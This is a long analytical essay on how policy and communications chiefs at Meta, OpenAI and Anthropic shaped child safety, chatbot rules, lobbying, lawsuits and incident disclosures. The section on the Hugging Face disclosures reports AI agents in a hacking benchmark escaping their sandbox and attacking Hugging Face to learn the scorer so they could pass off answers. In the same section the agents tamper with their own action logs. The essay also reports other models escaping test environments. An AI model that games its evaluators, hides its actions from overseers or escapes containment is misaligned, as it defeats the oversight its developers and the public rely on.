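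In 2021, Clegg asked for 45 more people to work on child safety. Sandberg, chief product officer Chris Cox and Naomi Gleit, another senior product executive, supported the request, according to emails released by a Senate committee and reported in Claims Journal's *Zuckerberg Turned Down 2021 Request for More Child-Safety Staff* (2024). Facebook added more than 13,000 jobs that year, about 290 for every one Clegg requested.

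Clegg didn't get them, and in November he sent Zuckerberg a smaller request, noting that the first "was not funded". Sandberg replied that she was supportive, but that budgets were tight and she couldn't promise anything. The emails don't show whether the company hired anyone as a result, and they include no reply from Zuckerberg. Massachusetts alleges that he ignored Clegg's August email.

Clegg's case for the staff was partly political. He told Zuckerberg that the work had become more urgent "from a policy perspective", because politicians in the US, the UK, the EU and Australia were worried about young people's mental health. He may have been protecting the company's reputation, but the 45 people would have worked on bullying and self-harm whatever his reasons. He sent his first email a few weeks before the Wall Street Journal began publishing stories based on Haugen's documents, which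 showed that the company knew Instagram could harm some teenage girls.

In an email to Zuckerberg and other executives, Clegg called age limits "unenforced (unenforceable?)" and said that the differences between Instagram's and Facebook's policies made it "difficult to claim we are doing all we can", according to InDaily Queensland's *Zuckerberg denies at trial that Instagram targets kids* (2026). He also said it was "just indefensible" to ban under-13s without any means of enforcing the ban, Taipei Times (2026) reported. When a lawyer confronted him with the emails in court, Zuckerberg said that app developers struggle to verify ages and that phone makers should do it. He also said the company was "in the right place now" on age checks.

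An experienced outsider had seen a danger to children before it became a scandal, told the founder plainly and won over some of the company's most senior people. This is what the optimists say such executives do, but it wasn't enough to get 45 people hired.

Clegg defended the company despite his private doubts. The New York Times' *Whistle-Blower to Accuse Facebook of Contributing to Jan. 6 Riot, Memo Says* (2021) reports that at the start of October 2021 he wrote a 1,500-word memo to staff defending Facebook against Haugen, who was about to appear on television. That month Facebook was citing its 40,000 safety workers. The figure was compatible with Clegg's complaint, since a company can employ many moderators and still have too few people studying what its app does to teenagers. But the public heard only the figure. An executive can argue for safety inside the company and still help to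 persuade outsiders that nothing is wrong, because both are part of the job.

Clegg's standing didn't suffer. He became president of global affairs in 2022, and Fortune described him that summer as one of the most influential members of Zuckerberg's inner circle.

### Kaplan takes over

In early January 2025, less than three weeks before Donald Trump returned to the White House, Meta announced that Clegg was leaving and that Kaplan would succeed him. Five days later it ended its third-party fact-checking programme in the United States and replaced it with notes written by users. It also relaxed its rules on subjects such as immigration and gender, and stopped scanning automatically for less serious violations. Kaplan wrote the announcement, and Zuckerberg argued in a video that the fact-checkers had been too politically biased and that Meta was removing too many innocent posts. He acknowledged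 the new approach would "catch less bad stuff".

The timing suggests that Kaplan may have been responsible, but accounts of his role differ slightly. Newton (2026), in *Joel Kaplan leaves Meta*, judged that Kaplan had a leading role in pushing the company to the right. Kaplan's associates told Allen that Kaplan was a leading internal advocate of applying Zuckerberg's free-expression principles consistently. In their account, he held Zuckerberg to a direction already chosen.

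Five days is also very little time for a new policy chief to design such a large change. Kaplan had been at the company since 2011 and may have spent years arguing for the change. Or Zuckerberg may have decided on it first and then promoted the person best placed to explain it to Republicans.

Sarah Wynn-Williams, who worked on Facebook's global public policy until 2017, puts more of the blame on the company's leadership as a whole. In her memoir, *Careless People* (2025), she describes trying to get her superiors to take hate speech in Myanmar seriously, and attributes their failure to do so to indifference rather than a plan. Meta called the book a mixture of old claims and false accusations, and said it had dismissed her for poor performance and toxic behaviour. A dismissed employee's memoir is weak evidence of other people's motives, but Facebook conceded in 2018 that it hadn't done enough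 to prevent its platform from being used to incite violence in Myanmar.

### The chatbot rules

Meta's chatbots are the part of its record closest to what the AI companies do. In early 2024 it released AI companions, chatbots that users could talk to as friends or romantic partners. Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026) reported that internal messages about the companions became public in January 2026 through New Mexico's child safety lawsuit.

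Some of Meta's safety staff objected before or around the release. In January 2024 Ravi Sinha, the head of child safety policy, wrote that under-18 romantic AI characters made for adults were not "advisable or defensible". Antigone Davis, the head of global safety, agreed that staff should push to block them. Employees also wanted parents to be able to turn the chatbots off.

Clegg thought the approach unwise. He worried that sexual conversations might become teenagers' main use of the companions, and asked, "Is that really what we want these products to be known for?" He also predicted an "inevitable societal backlash".

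The staff won part of the argument. According to one message, Zuckerberg believed that Meta should block explicit conversations with at least the younger teenagers, and that adults shouldn't have romantic conversations with under-18 characters. But according to a summary of a meeting that February, he wanted the rules to be "less restrictive than proposed". In March, employees wrote that he had rejected parental controls. One said they had "pushed hard" for the controls, but the managers in charge of generative AI had refused, citing a decision by "Mark".

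Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, accused New Mexico of "cherry-picking documents" and said that even those showed that Zuckerberg gave instructions to keep explicit chatbots away from younger users. Reuters noted that the documents cited in the filing included no messages written by Zuckerberg. The employees may therefore have been repeating a decision at second or third hand, and managers sometimes invoke a founder's name to end an argument.

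In August 2025, Reuters' *Meta's AI rules have let bots hold sensual chats with kids* revealed the company's written rules for its chatbots, a document of more than 200 pages called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". The rules set out what staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training the chatbots. They allowed a chatbot to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with a child, give false medical information and help a user argue that Black people are less intelligent than white people.

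Meta's rules set some limits, such as barring chatbots from describing a child under 13 in terms that indicated sexual desirability. But the rules allowed a chatbot to tell a minor, "I take your hand, guiding you to the bed", according to *Meta backtracks on rules letting chatbots be creepy to kids*.

Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved these standards. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed the passages about flirtation and romantic role-play with children after Reuters asked about them. It said the approval had been a mistake. In January 2026 it withdrew the AI companions from teenagers until it had built a new version.

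The approval suggests that a policy department's sign-off can't be relied on to keep a product safe. Clegg led the department that reviewed the standards at the time he objected to sexualised companions, though this doesn't show that he or Kaplan read the document. The staff who approved it may have missed a few terrible examples among 200 pages, or seen them and judged that the leadership wanted permissive rules. Zuckerberg had reportedly told the team to make the chatbots more engaging after more cautious versions seemed "boring".

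A better review process might have caught the examples if the staff missed them, but it would have changed little if they were deferring to what they thought Zuckerberg wanted. Either way, Meta corrected the rules because a reporter had obtained them.

### The 2026 trials and the succession

Juries and judges examined Meta's treatment of children in several cases in 2026.

| Case | Result | Amount | Meta's response |
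|---|---|---|---|
| New Mexico, child safety | Jury found that Meta broke consumer law; judge ruled its platforms a public nuisance | $942 million | Said it would appeal |
| Los Angeles, one young woman | Jury found that Meta and Google negligently designed their apps and acted with malice | $6 million, of which Meta owed $4.2 million | Appealed |
| 52 attorneys general | Settlement during a trial in Oakland | Up to $17.1 billion | Denied the allegations |

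The New Mexico jury found that Meta knowingly harmed children's mental health and hid what it knew about child sexual exploitation on its apps, according to the Associated Press' *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review* (2026). The jury counted 75,000 violations and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, or $375 million, according to the New Mexico Department of Justice's *State of New Mexico v. Meta* (2026). In August the judge added $567 million for treatment and prevention and ordered five years of supervised changes, including better age checks and limits on how chatbots interact with children. Meta replied that it works hard to keep people safe and has been open about the difficulty of finding harmful content.

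In the Los Angeles case, a woman said that Instagram and YouTube had been addictive. The jury found that the apps' design had substantially contributed to her mental health problems (Daily Journal, *Landmark verdict targets social media design, awards $6 million*, 2026). Meta said that teenagers' mental health is "profoundly complex and cannot be linked to a single app" (Michigan Public, *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial*, 2026). It has since appealed the verdict (ABC News, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026).

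Bansal and Hendrix (2026) point out in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* that the settlement established no wrongdoing. Still, the settlement will change the product most. Meta agreed to limit under-18s to two hours a day on its apps, keep them off between midnight and 6 a.m., hide the "likes" on their posts and stop offering them filters that imitate cosmetic surgery (Smalley, 2026, *Meta pledges to overhaul kids' safety protections, pay $17 billion*). James Steyer of Common Sense Media called Meta's decision to settle proof that "the prospect of paying real money works" (quoted in Bansal and Hendrix, 2026).

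These measures go far beyond anything Clegg is known to have obtained by persuasion. His emails did have some effect in the end, though. Lawyers used them against Meta because they proved that a senior executive had warned the founder years earlier. An adviser who loses an argument inside a company can still strengthen a later case against it by putting the warning in writing. (The danger is that other executives notice this and stop writing things down.)

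The juries decided what Meta knew and did as a company, but not who within it was responsible. They did not need to decide whether Clegg could have pushed harder or whether Zuckerberg had read his emails. The verdicts are also being challenged.

In a separate New Mexico privacy case, a jury found that Meta had wilfully lied 26 times, on subjects including its handling of personal data, hate speech and misinformation, according to Law360's *Meta Lied About Data Privacy, New Mexico Jury Finds*. Global News' *Meta ordered to pay US$25B after jury says it misled consumers* (2026) reported that the state had won an order for $25 billion by late October 2026. This case bears more directly on communications staff because it concerned what the company told the public.

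C.J. Mahoney, Meta's chief legal officer since January 2026, led the settlement with the attorneys general. Mahoney will take on some of the policy work when Kaplan leaves in 2027, and Dina Powell McCormick, the company's president, will take on external affairs. Both also hold other powers. Mahoney runs Meta's legal department, and Powell McCormick sits on its management committee and helps lead the building of its AI infrastructure.

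If formal power matters more than the title of policy chief, they should be better placed than Clegg was to change the product. But Powell McCormick will also have a stronger reason to stay on good terms with politicians, since she needs their consent for the infrastructure she is building.

Meta has tended to choose policy chiefs who suit the politics of the moment. It hired Clegg, a former member of the European Parliament, when regulators were turning against it, and promoted Kaplan, a Republican, just before Trump's return. *Meta shifts policy chief ahead of US midterm elections* (Hoffman, 2026) notes that Kaplan's departure became public shortly before midterms in which forecasters expected Democrats to do well. By then Meta was recruiting people from both parties, including former aides to Trump and to the Democratic congressman Jim Clyburn. It spent $26.29 million on federal lobbying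 in 2025, according to *Meta hires bipartisan political team* (Hutchinson, 2026).

This pattern fits the economists' evidence that clients pay lobbyists more for connections than for expertise.

### Clegg after Meta

At a conference in Amsterdam in September 2026, after he had left Meta, Clegg said that AI labs couldn't keep "marking your own homework for the next 10, 20 years". He called for minimum standards of transparency, testing and accountability that would apply to every company, but didn't necessarily call for tests before release (Constantin, 2026, *Nick Clegg says AI labs can't keep marking their own homework*). In October he dismissed technology leaders' direst warnings about AI as "apocalyptic hyperbole" and said the idea of a Terminator-like robot that would "zap us all" was "just nonsense" (Lester, 2026, *AI warnings by tech leaders are 'apocalyptic hyperbole', says Sir Nick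 Clegg*).

He has a large financial interest in the subject. In March 2026 Clegg and Sandberg joined the board of Nscale, a British company that builds data centres for AI. His 917,460 shares would be worth about $18 million at the valuation that Nscale was reportedly seeking for its stock market listing, according to Ingham (2026), in *Nick Clegg's Nscale shares worth $18m as data centre firm plans float*. Nscale has a $45 billion contract with Anthropic and others worth $44 billion with Microsoft. Its prospectus gives his "deep relationships with governments and regulatory bodies worldwide" as one of his qualifications. (Fidji Simo, formerly of Facebook and OpenAI, has joined the board too.)

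Both of Clegg's positions suit a data centre company. Nscale would suffer if fear of AI led governments to restrict the largest models, or if public anger stopped construction. In Amsterdam he cited the cancellation of many American data centre projects as evidence of a backlash that would get worse without common standards. Someone with his shares would want to reassure the public, and modest regulation might do that.

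Clegg's interest doesn't make him wrong, and his view of self-regulation fits what he saw at Meta, where he told the founder in writing that a safeguard didn't work and couldn't get it fixed. His dismissal of catastrophe is less persuasive. A film robot is the easiest version of the worry to mock, but people who fear an AI disaster mostly worry about other things, such as a model that evades its operators' controls. Running Meta's global affairs gave him no special knowledge of how likely that is.

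### Did the policy chiefs cause any of this?

In the two best-documented disagreements, over the 45 staff and the AI companions, Clegg wanted more caution than the company adopted. Where the policy department got its way, Zuckerberg often seems to have agreed with it. Election Law Blog's *Deep dive from BuzzFeed* quotes BuzzFeed's investigation of the policy team's influence. The company explained its decision on the conspiracy theorist Alex Jones, which also affected its bans of other extremists, by saying that "Mark called for a more nuanced policy". Two former employees said that this policy delayed the removal of militant groups such as the Oath Keepers. According to the 2020 memo, senior executives, sometimes including Zuckerberg himself, likewise made the final decision on several prominent posts.

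This pattern suggests that the policy chiefs had influence when they gave Zuckerberg advice he was already willing to accept. The pattern isn't proof, because an executive who changes a founder's mind in conversation will later appear to have agreed with the founder all along. The best evidence would be a decision in which Zuckerberg took one side in writing, the policy chief took the other, and Zuckerberg then gave way. Zuckerberg's replies to Clegg's two requests for staff, if he sent any, would also help, as would dated drafts of the January 2025 changes. The drafts could show whether Kaplan or Zuckerberg proposed ending fact-checking and whether Clegg had resisted it.

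At Uber, the chief executive changed while Hazelbaker kept the same job, and the company's conduct improved. Meta instead kept Zuckerberg and replaced Clegg with Kaplan as policy chief, and the rules changed within a week. The change at Meta would be stronger evidence that the policy chief matters a great deal if the American presidency had not been changing hands in the same month. A founder who wanted to please the new government would have produced the same result. Kaplan's departure in 2027 may be no easier to interpret, since it will follow the midterms.

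A better test would use Meta's policy heads in other countries. Many have left while Zuckerberg has run the company, and some must have done so when the government stayed the same. A researcher with access to the enforcement records could check whether Meta treated the ruling party's rule-breaking posts differently after a new policy head arrived. If it did, the person in the job mattered. If enforcement changed only when the government did, Meta was probably responding to whoever held power, and its policy heads were carrying out the company's response.

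## What changed at OpenAI and Anthropic

Sam Altman has run OpenAI throughout, apart from a few days in November 2023, but Chris Lehane replaced Anna Makanju as its head of policy in August 2024. If political professionals change what companies do, OpenAI's conduct should differ before and after that date. It does, but some of the change began earlier. And in 2026, with Lehane still in the job, OpenAI started to support the kind of state law it had lobbied against.

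### From a licence to a veto

Makanju sat behind Altman at the May 2023 Senate hearing where Altman called for licensing. Lapowsky writes that lawmakers called the approach "refreshing". OpenAI risked little by asking for a licence when no legislature was close to requiring one, so the hearing is weak evidence of how the company would have treated a real bill under Makanju.

Scott Wiener, a California state senator, soon supplied one. His SB 1047 would have required safety tests for the largest models, and OpenAI opposed it in August 2024, arguing that Congress should regulate AI instead. Wiener replied that he would prefer that too, but doubted that Congress would act. He added that the bill only asked large labs to do the testing they had already promised, according to PYMNTS's *California Senator Responds to OpenAI Opposition to AI Bill*. OpenAI reportedly also put plans for more office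 space in San Francisco on hold while it pressed Governor Gavin Newsom for a veto, which he granted. (The company declined to tell Lapowsky anything about the offices.)

OpenAI says it opposed SB 1047 before Lehane officially took the policy post. That weakens the case that he caused the change but doesn't rule it out, because he had already been at the company for months as vice president of public works and could have influenced its position in that role.

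Under Lehane, OpenAI asked for something different from a licence. In March 2025 it proposed that developers who voluntarily let a federal institute review their models should get protection from liability and from state rules on the security of frontier models. According to Insurance Journal (2025), Lehane said part of the incentive should be not having to "go through the state stuff".

That August he wrote to Newsom (Lehane 2025, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*) and asked California to treat a developer as complying with its safety rules if the developer had signed the European Union's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI already had such an agreement and had just announced that it would sign the code, so under its own proposal it would have complied with California's law without doing anything new.

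| Bill | Main requirements | OpenAI's position |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | Safety tests before release; the state could sue over harm | Opposed it, August 2024 |
| California SB 53 (signed September 2025) | Companies with revenue of $500 million or more publish a safety framework and report serious incidents | Lobbied against it in 2025; supported it by June 2026; asked for a tougher version in August 2026 |
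| New York RAISE Act (signed December 2025) | Much the same as SB 53, after the governor rewrote it | Lehane praised the rewrite, December 2025; supported it by June 2026 |
| Illinois SB 315 (passed 2026) | Similar rules, plus independent audits | Supported it by June 2026, after backing a weaker Illinois bill |

### The reversal of 2026

Both the company and the bills had changed. After the fight over SB 1047, state legislators moved from liability towards transparency, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025) described. SB 53 became law only after its supporters softened it to overcome the industry's objections, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. A company could therefore oppose the first bill and support the later ones without changing its views.

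OpenAI did go further than that. In July, Lehane urged states to copy the common elements of the three laws and add little to them, warning of "policy creep" (Lehane, 2026, *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*). By September he had endorsed four more California bills, which covered independent safety assessors, standards for AI auditors, protections for children who use companion chatbots, and screening of orders for synthetic DNA (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). He acknowledged that OpenAI had earlier declined to endorse some of them, and said it had reconsidered because of the recent jump in what models could do.

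A company gives up little by endorsing a bill after it has passed the legislature. All four bills had reached that stage and needed only Newsom's signature. SB 53 and the RAISE Act were already law when OpenAI listed them in its June agenda, which also asked Congress for a federal law that would override state rules on the same risks.

In August, OpenAI's global affairs team made a more substantial request, asking California to require developers to monitor models during training and testing and to protect them better against theft and escape. OpenAI said its own new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control systems company, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such rules could become a "moat" that keeps out smaller competitors,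 but might also be necessary.

SB 53 exempts companies with revenue below $500 million, which weakens the theory that OpenAI wanted regulation as a moat against smaller competitors. The rivals that would have to match its spending are mostly Google, Anthropic and Meta. But OpenAI was already paying for these safeguards, so the rule would have cost it little extra. Lehane's team was negotiating a safety rule that would bind all the large developers, as an optimist would say, but it was also making competitors share a cost OpenAI couldn't avoid, as a critic would say.

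Stan (2026), in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue*, offers a simple way to reconcile OpenAI's appeals to Washington with its appeals to the states: "The constant is not the venue, it is who holds the pen." This fits the record up to the summer better than it fits September, when OpenAI was backing bills that others had written and that it hadn't wanted.

### Subpoenas and resignations

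OpenAI announced in December 2024 that it planned to restructure as a for-profit company, and several non-profit groups objected. One of them, a small AI safety group called Encode, filed a brief against the plan in an existing lawsuit brought by Elon Musk, an estranged co-founder of OpenAI.

OpenAI served subpoenas on leaders of several of these groups. A sheriff's deputy took one to the home of Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel. The subpoena demanded documents about his communications with Musk, including any about SB 53, which Encode supported. Calvin accused OpenAI of trying to intimidate supporters of a bill that would regulate it. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, called the subpoenas "a routine step in litigation", and OpenAI says its lawyers, not Lehane, handle such requests.

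Musk was suing OpenAI, so the company could reasonably ask whether he was also paying its other critics. Calvin denied that Musk funded Encode, though Encode has received money from the Future of Life Institute, which has received money from Musk. The connection between a safety bill and OpenAI's restructuring is much less clear.

The subpoenas fit Lehane's advice to expose critics' backers, but aggressive litigators could have thought of them without him. Jay Edelson represents the family of a teenager who died by suicide after using ChatGPT. He told Lapowsky that OpenAI's demands in that case, which included guest lists from the memorial service, read like opposition research. He also said he had no evidence that Lehane was involved, and OpenAI denies that he was.

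The complaints about research are also suggestive. Miles Brundage, who had worked on policy research at OpenAI for years, left in October 2024 and wrote that the limits on what he could publish "have become too much". Tom Cunningham, the economist who complained that his team was becoming an advocacy arm, and at least one other researcher left later. A former employee told Lapowsky that some safety staff left partly because of Lehane's growing influence.

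OpenAI wouldn't discuss individual departures. Its spokesperson said the policy team relies on technical advice. The spokesperson also credited Lehane with pushing the company to hire Aaron Chatterji, a former chief economist of the US Commerce Department, as its chief economist.

Miles Brundage left about two months after Lehane took over policy, and the limits he complained of had presumably been tightening for longer. The timing of Tom Cunningham's complaint fits Lehane's tenure better, but any company that sells AI has a reason to dislike research on the harm AI does to the economy, whoever runs its policy team. Both men could say what OpenAI stopped them from publishing, but probably not who made the decision.

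### Leading the Future

Lehane's connection to Leading the Future is better documented. The super PAC started in August 2025 to oppose varied state AI laws and the politicians who proposed them. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife, Anna, pledged $50 million and had each given $12.5 million by mid-2026. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each, according to Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*.

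The network's first target was Alex Bores, the New York assemblymember who sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. It spent about $8.2 million against him. Fearn (2026) reports in *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* that groups favouring AI safeguards spent more than $19 million supporting him, but he narrowly lost.

OpenAI acknowledges that the organisers of the super PAC Leading the Future consulted Lehane when they set it up, and says he has no current involvement. Transformer found that people in AI policy circles think he also picked Josh Vlasto, one of the super PAC's two leaders. Neither OpenAI nor Leading the Future denied this when Transformer asked.

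By the spring of 2026, OpenAI staff were objecting to the company's links to the super PAC and its support for an Illinois bill that would have shielded AI companies from liability. An employee told Transformer that staff pressed Lehane at a tense meeting in May to clarify the company's relationship with the super PAC.

On June 1 OpenAI published a statement saying that it had never given money to a super PAC or a candidate, that the Brockmans had acted in a personal capacity, and that it did not direct Leading the Future or "have visibility into their operations". Some staff were relieved. Shantanu Jain, a technical researcher, said they could now show congressional aides a post that criticised the super PAC's tactics.

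But the statement left out Lehane's part in the founding and conflicted with text messages Nathan Leamer had sent Transformer on May 3. Leamer runs Build American AI, which is affiliated with the super PAC and doesn't have to name its donors. He wrote that four entities funded his project and that "OpenAI is just one of them". When Transformer later asked how the work was divided, he replied that "the corporate funders all have a say", although they dealt with Vlasto and his co-leader, Zac Moffat, rather than with him.

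Leading the Future answered that neither it nor any affiliate had ever received money from OpenAI, and that Moffat and Vlasto alone made its decisions. OpenAI said that neither it nor the Brockmans had donated to Build American AI.

Leamer's messages don't prove that OpenAI paid anything, since he may have been using the company's name as shorthand for its president, Brockman. If so, the distinction between Brockman's money and OpenAI's meant little to someone who was running part of the operation, even though the whole statement depends on it. Brockman helps run the company, and Jill Hazelbaker now reports to him.

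In 2025 the super PAC, Leading the Future, and Build American AI ran a $10 million campaign for a federal law to override state AI laws. In the weeks after the staff complaints, OpenAI dropped its support for the Illinois liability bill and endorsed the stronger SB 315. Build American AI endorsed SB 315 too, after it had passed, and Leading the Future endorsed the RAISE Act after spending millions against the man who wrote it. Another group that Andreessen Horowitz backs had opposed both bills. These endorsements look more like OpenAI's influence than the investors', though a super PAC may simply find it easier to support laws it can no longer stop.

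By July, seven current OpenAI employees had given more than $215,000 to Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC created partly to counter Leading the Future. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a research engineer, gave $200,000 of that, and said four years of safety research could be wasted unless it led to rules that hold companies accountable. Guardrails Alliance had reported about $742,000 in receipts by the end of June, compared with $75.8 million for Leading the Future.

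In October, *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) reported on internal Slack messages about the politics of the dispute, beginning with Kwon's preview to staff of the June 1 statement. The same day, *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) described elite researchers as leading a rebellion at OpenAI and Anthropic.

These researchers had no formal power over Brockman or Lehane, but they could embarrass the company or resign, and OpenAI would have struggled to replace them. They seem to have influenced Brockman, the company's president, which suggests that formal powers are not the only ones that matter.

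### The Hugging Face disclosures

OpenAI had no communications chief when its agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. In September, the company told Fortune it still wasn't rushing to fill the post, according to Forlini.

The attack grew out of a test in which OpenAI asked its models to solve the hacking problems in a benchmark called ExploitGym. OpenAI had switched off the usual safety filters to measure the models' full ability. The models were not supposed to have internet access.

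| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| May 26 | Agents first get past OpenAI's barrier to the internet |
| June 27 and July 5 | OpenAI's security systems flag suspicious activity, but the tests continue |
| July 8–13 | Agents attack Hugging Face |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| July 20 | OpenAI finds evidence that its own agents were responsible |
| July 21 | OpenAI admits this publicly |
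| July 28–29 | OpenAI reveals that the models also got into accounts on other services, and announces an outside assessment |
| Early August | OpenAI staff tell a security conference about the agents' message board |
| August 26 | OpenAI publishes a 37-page report; METR and Redwood Research, two independent research groups, publish 91 pages |

OpenAI therefore went public within about a day of finding out, which is the quick disclosure that optimists hope for. No law required it to. According to KQED, SB 53 requires companies to tell the state only about incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and it exempts the kind of safety test that OpenAI was running.

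However, Hugging Face had already publicly disclosed the attack and was investigating it. If it had traced the agents to OpenAI first, OpenAI would have looked much worse, so even a company that cared only about its reputation would have confessed.

The day before, OpenAI had announced that another unreleased model had escaped its test environment and posted to GitHub, a site for sharing code, and that the company had paused the model. This smaller disclosure may be more revealing, because nobody outside OpenAI seems to have been demanding an explanation of the incident.

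OpenAI's first account of the Hugging Face attack was milder than the later ones. Its title described the two companies as "partnering" to address a security incident, and the text said the models were "hyperfocused" on finding solutions to the test (OpenAI, 2026). METR and Redwood found that the agents had already worked out how to produce the answers. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could pass off their answers as honest solutions. They also had a large project to tamper with the logs of their own actions. About 1,200 agents had exchanged 70,000 messages, and some 700 joined the attack, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026).

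OpenAI had called its first findings preliminary, so it may not have known any of this in July. But the facts came out in instalments over five weeks, which Lehane's book advises against.

The August reports didn't satisfy everyone. OpenAI withheld the instructions it had given the agents. Its report was almost all text, while Hugging Face's shorter report included code and evidence from its systems. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, asked for the agents' logs on August 10 but didn't get them. Casar (2026) listed questions OpenAI still hadn't answered, including how often its models had reached the internet without permission, whether staff had disconnected monitoring in earlier tests, and how the company had classified the models under its own safety framework. He also complained that OpenAI had given "hand-picked investigators six days of supervised access".

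METR saw its access differently and thanked OpenAI for "an excellent precedent". Casar and METR could both be right, because OpenAI had let outsiders read about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' reasoning, which is unusual, but had also chosen the outsiders and the dates they could examine.

Security researchers and executives wanted the technical lessons, Fortune (2026) reported in July, and 15 state attorneys general asked for information, according to CyberScoop. In September Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, opened an investigation and complained that OpenAI had "redacted many important details", Axios reported. But OpenAI had promised a technical report by the end of July, before Casar or Hawley wrote, so Congress did not prompt the report.

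A permanent communications chief might have chosen a less coy title, but the worst delay had nothing to do with communications. OpenAI's systems flagged trouble on June 27. The company didn't learn about the attack on Hugging Face until a week after it happened, and its press office could disclose only what the monitoring had caught.

### Three dismissals

The most troubling event for OpenAI's safety culture came after the disclosures, when the company dismissed three members of its safety staff, according to an October 1 report in the Wall Street Journal. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager.

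OpenAI said that all three had "mishandled sensitive information" and that it had found a pattern of misconduct. It did not link the dismissals to METR or to the incident. Korbak said the company told him verbally that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said the reason given to her was access to an executive's email. She said the company had granted that access for recruiting and failed to remove it when asked. Both accounts are in Forlini (2026), *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*.

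Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote to the bodies that oversee safety at OpenAI, including the board's Safety and Security Committee. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they denied leaking to the press and argued that sudden dismissals for conduct "considered normal last month" leave everyone else unsure what is allowed. They feared that OpenAI would use their case as a pretext for ending its work with METR.

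That fear has proved wrong so far, since METR was among the four outside groups that OpenAI named in November for its embedded assessments. Their other fear is harder to check. OpenAI may have had good reasons to dismiss them, and employers often can't publish such reasons. But colleagues who see two incident investigators lose their jobs will draw their own conclusions. In July, Sneha Revanur, who founded Encode, told Fearn that the donations to Guardrails Alliance suggested OpenAI's staff felt free to oppose their leaders. It would be useful to know whether she still thought so in October.

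### Anthropic

Anthropic was friendlier to safety laws than OpenAI from the start. It asked for changes that narrowed SB 1047, and in August 2024 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Newsom that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, a few days before the legislature passed it and a month after Lehane's letter asking for an alternative way to comply. But in June 2025 Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's co-founders, worried that the RAISE Act was too broad and might hurt smaller companies, though Anthropic welcomed the version that New York's governor signed.

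Anthropic also spends money on politics. In February 2026 it gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. The usual objections to corporate money in elections apply to this donation too. But Anthropic gave the money openly and in its own name, so voters could tell whose interests it served. By contrast, OpenAI's staff had to hold a meeting to find out how their company was connected to its president's super PAC.

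The dispute with the Pentagon is better evidence of what Anthropic will do when its principles conflict with its interests. The company refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon blacklisted it. An adviser who wanted only to preserve good relations with the government would probably have recommended giving way.

All of this happened before Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar became chief global affairs officer in August 2026. The study he co-led informed SB 53, but he was outside the company's management at the time. His appointment therefore looks more like a result of Anthropic's policy than a cause of it. Four months is also too short to see much effect from his appointment.

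The Pentagon dispute may eventually test the critics' account of such jobs, because part of Cuéllar's job is to find common ground with the Trump administration. If Anthropic settles by dropping its limits on surveillance or weapons, the critics will look right. If Cuéllar gets the blacklisting lifted and Anthropic keeps both limits, he will have done something valuable that an engineer probably couldn't.

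The two companies look more alike on disclosure. In April, a researcher challenged an early version of Mythos, one of Anthropic's models, to escape from its sealed-off test system. It succeeded and then reached the wider internet on its own, according to KQED, and Anthropic made this public. Days after OpenAI's admission in July, Anthropic and Meta disclosed breakouts of their own, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Both OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed failures that the law let them keep quiet, although Anthropic had a chief communications officer throughout and OpenAI had none.

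Anthropic has discontented staff too. Mrinank Sharma, a senior safety researcher, left with a public note about "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", but he didn't explain what he had in mind.

### Other explanations

Lehane held the same job when OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 and when the company asked California to toughen it, so something other than his presence must explain the change in position.

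The board crisis of November 2023 is a good explanation for OpenAI's earlier, harder line. Directors removed Altman, he returned within days, and the people who had helped him, including Lehane, gained influence. If Altman came back determined not to be constrained, he would have wanted someone combative in the policy job and would have opposed SB 1047 whoever held it. But the events of 2023 don't explain why the company softened its position in 2026.

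Commercial growth also explains only part of OpenAI's behavior. A company with more customers and investors has more to lose from regulation, which fits OpenAI's record up to 2025. But by 2026 it was preparing to sell shares and had even more to lose, yet it supported more rules. Growth does help explain why it wanted the same rules everywhere, because a large company with products in every state benefits greatly from having to meet only one standard.

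As an explanation, staff pressure fits the Illinois reversal best. Employees complained, and within weeks OpenAI had switched to the stronger bill. The pressure was also broad, since 394 employees signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier, according to Korbak and his colleagues' letter. But *Inside the next phase of OpenAI’s political strategy* (Bordelon, 2026) reported on May 20 that Lehane was already persuading Democratic states to pass laws that suited his plan for a national framework. SB 315 suited that plan, so OpenAI had a reason to support it even without the complaints.

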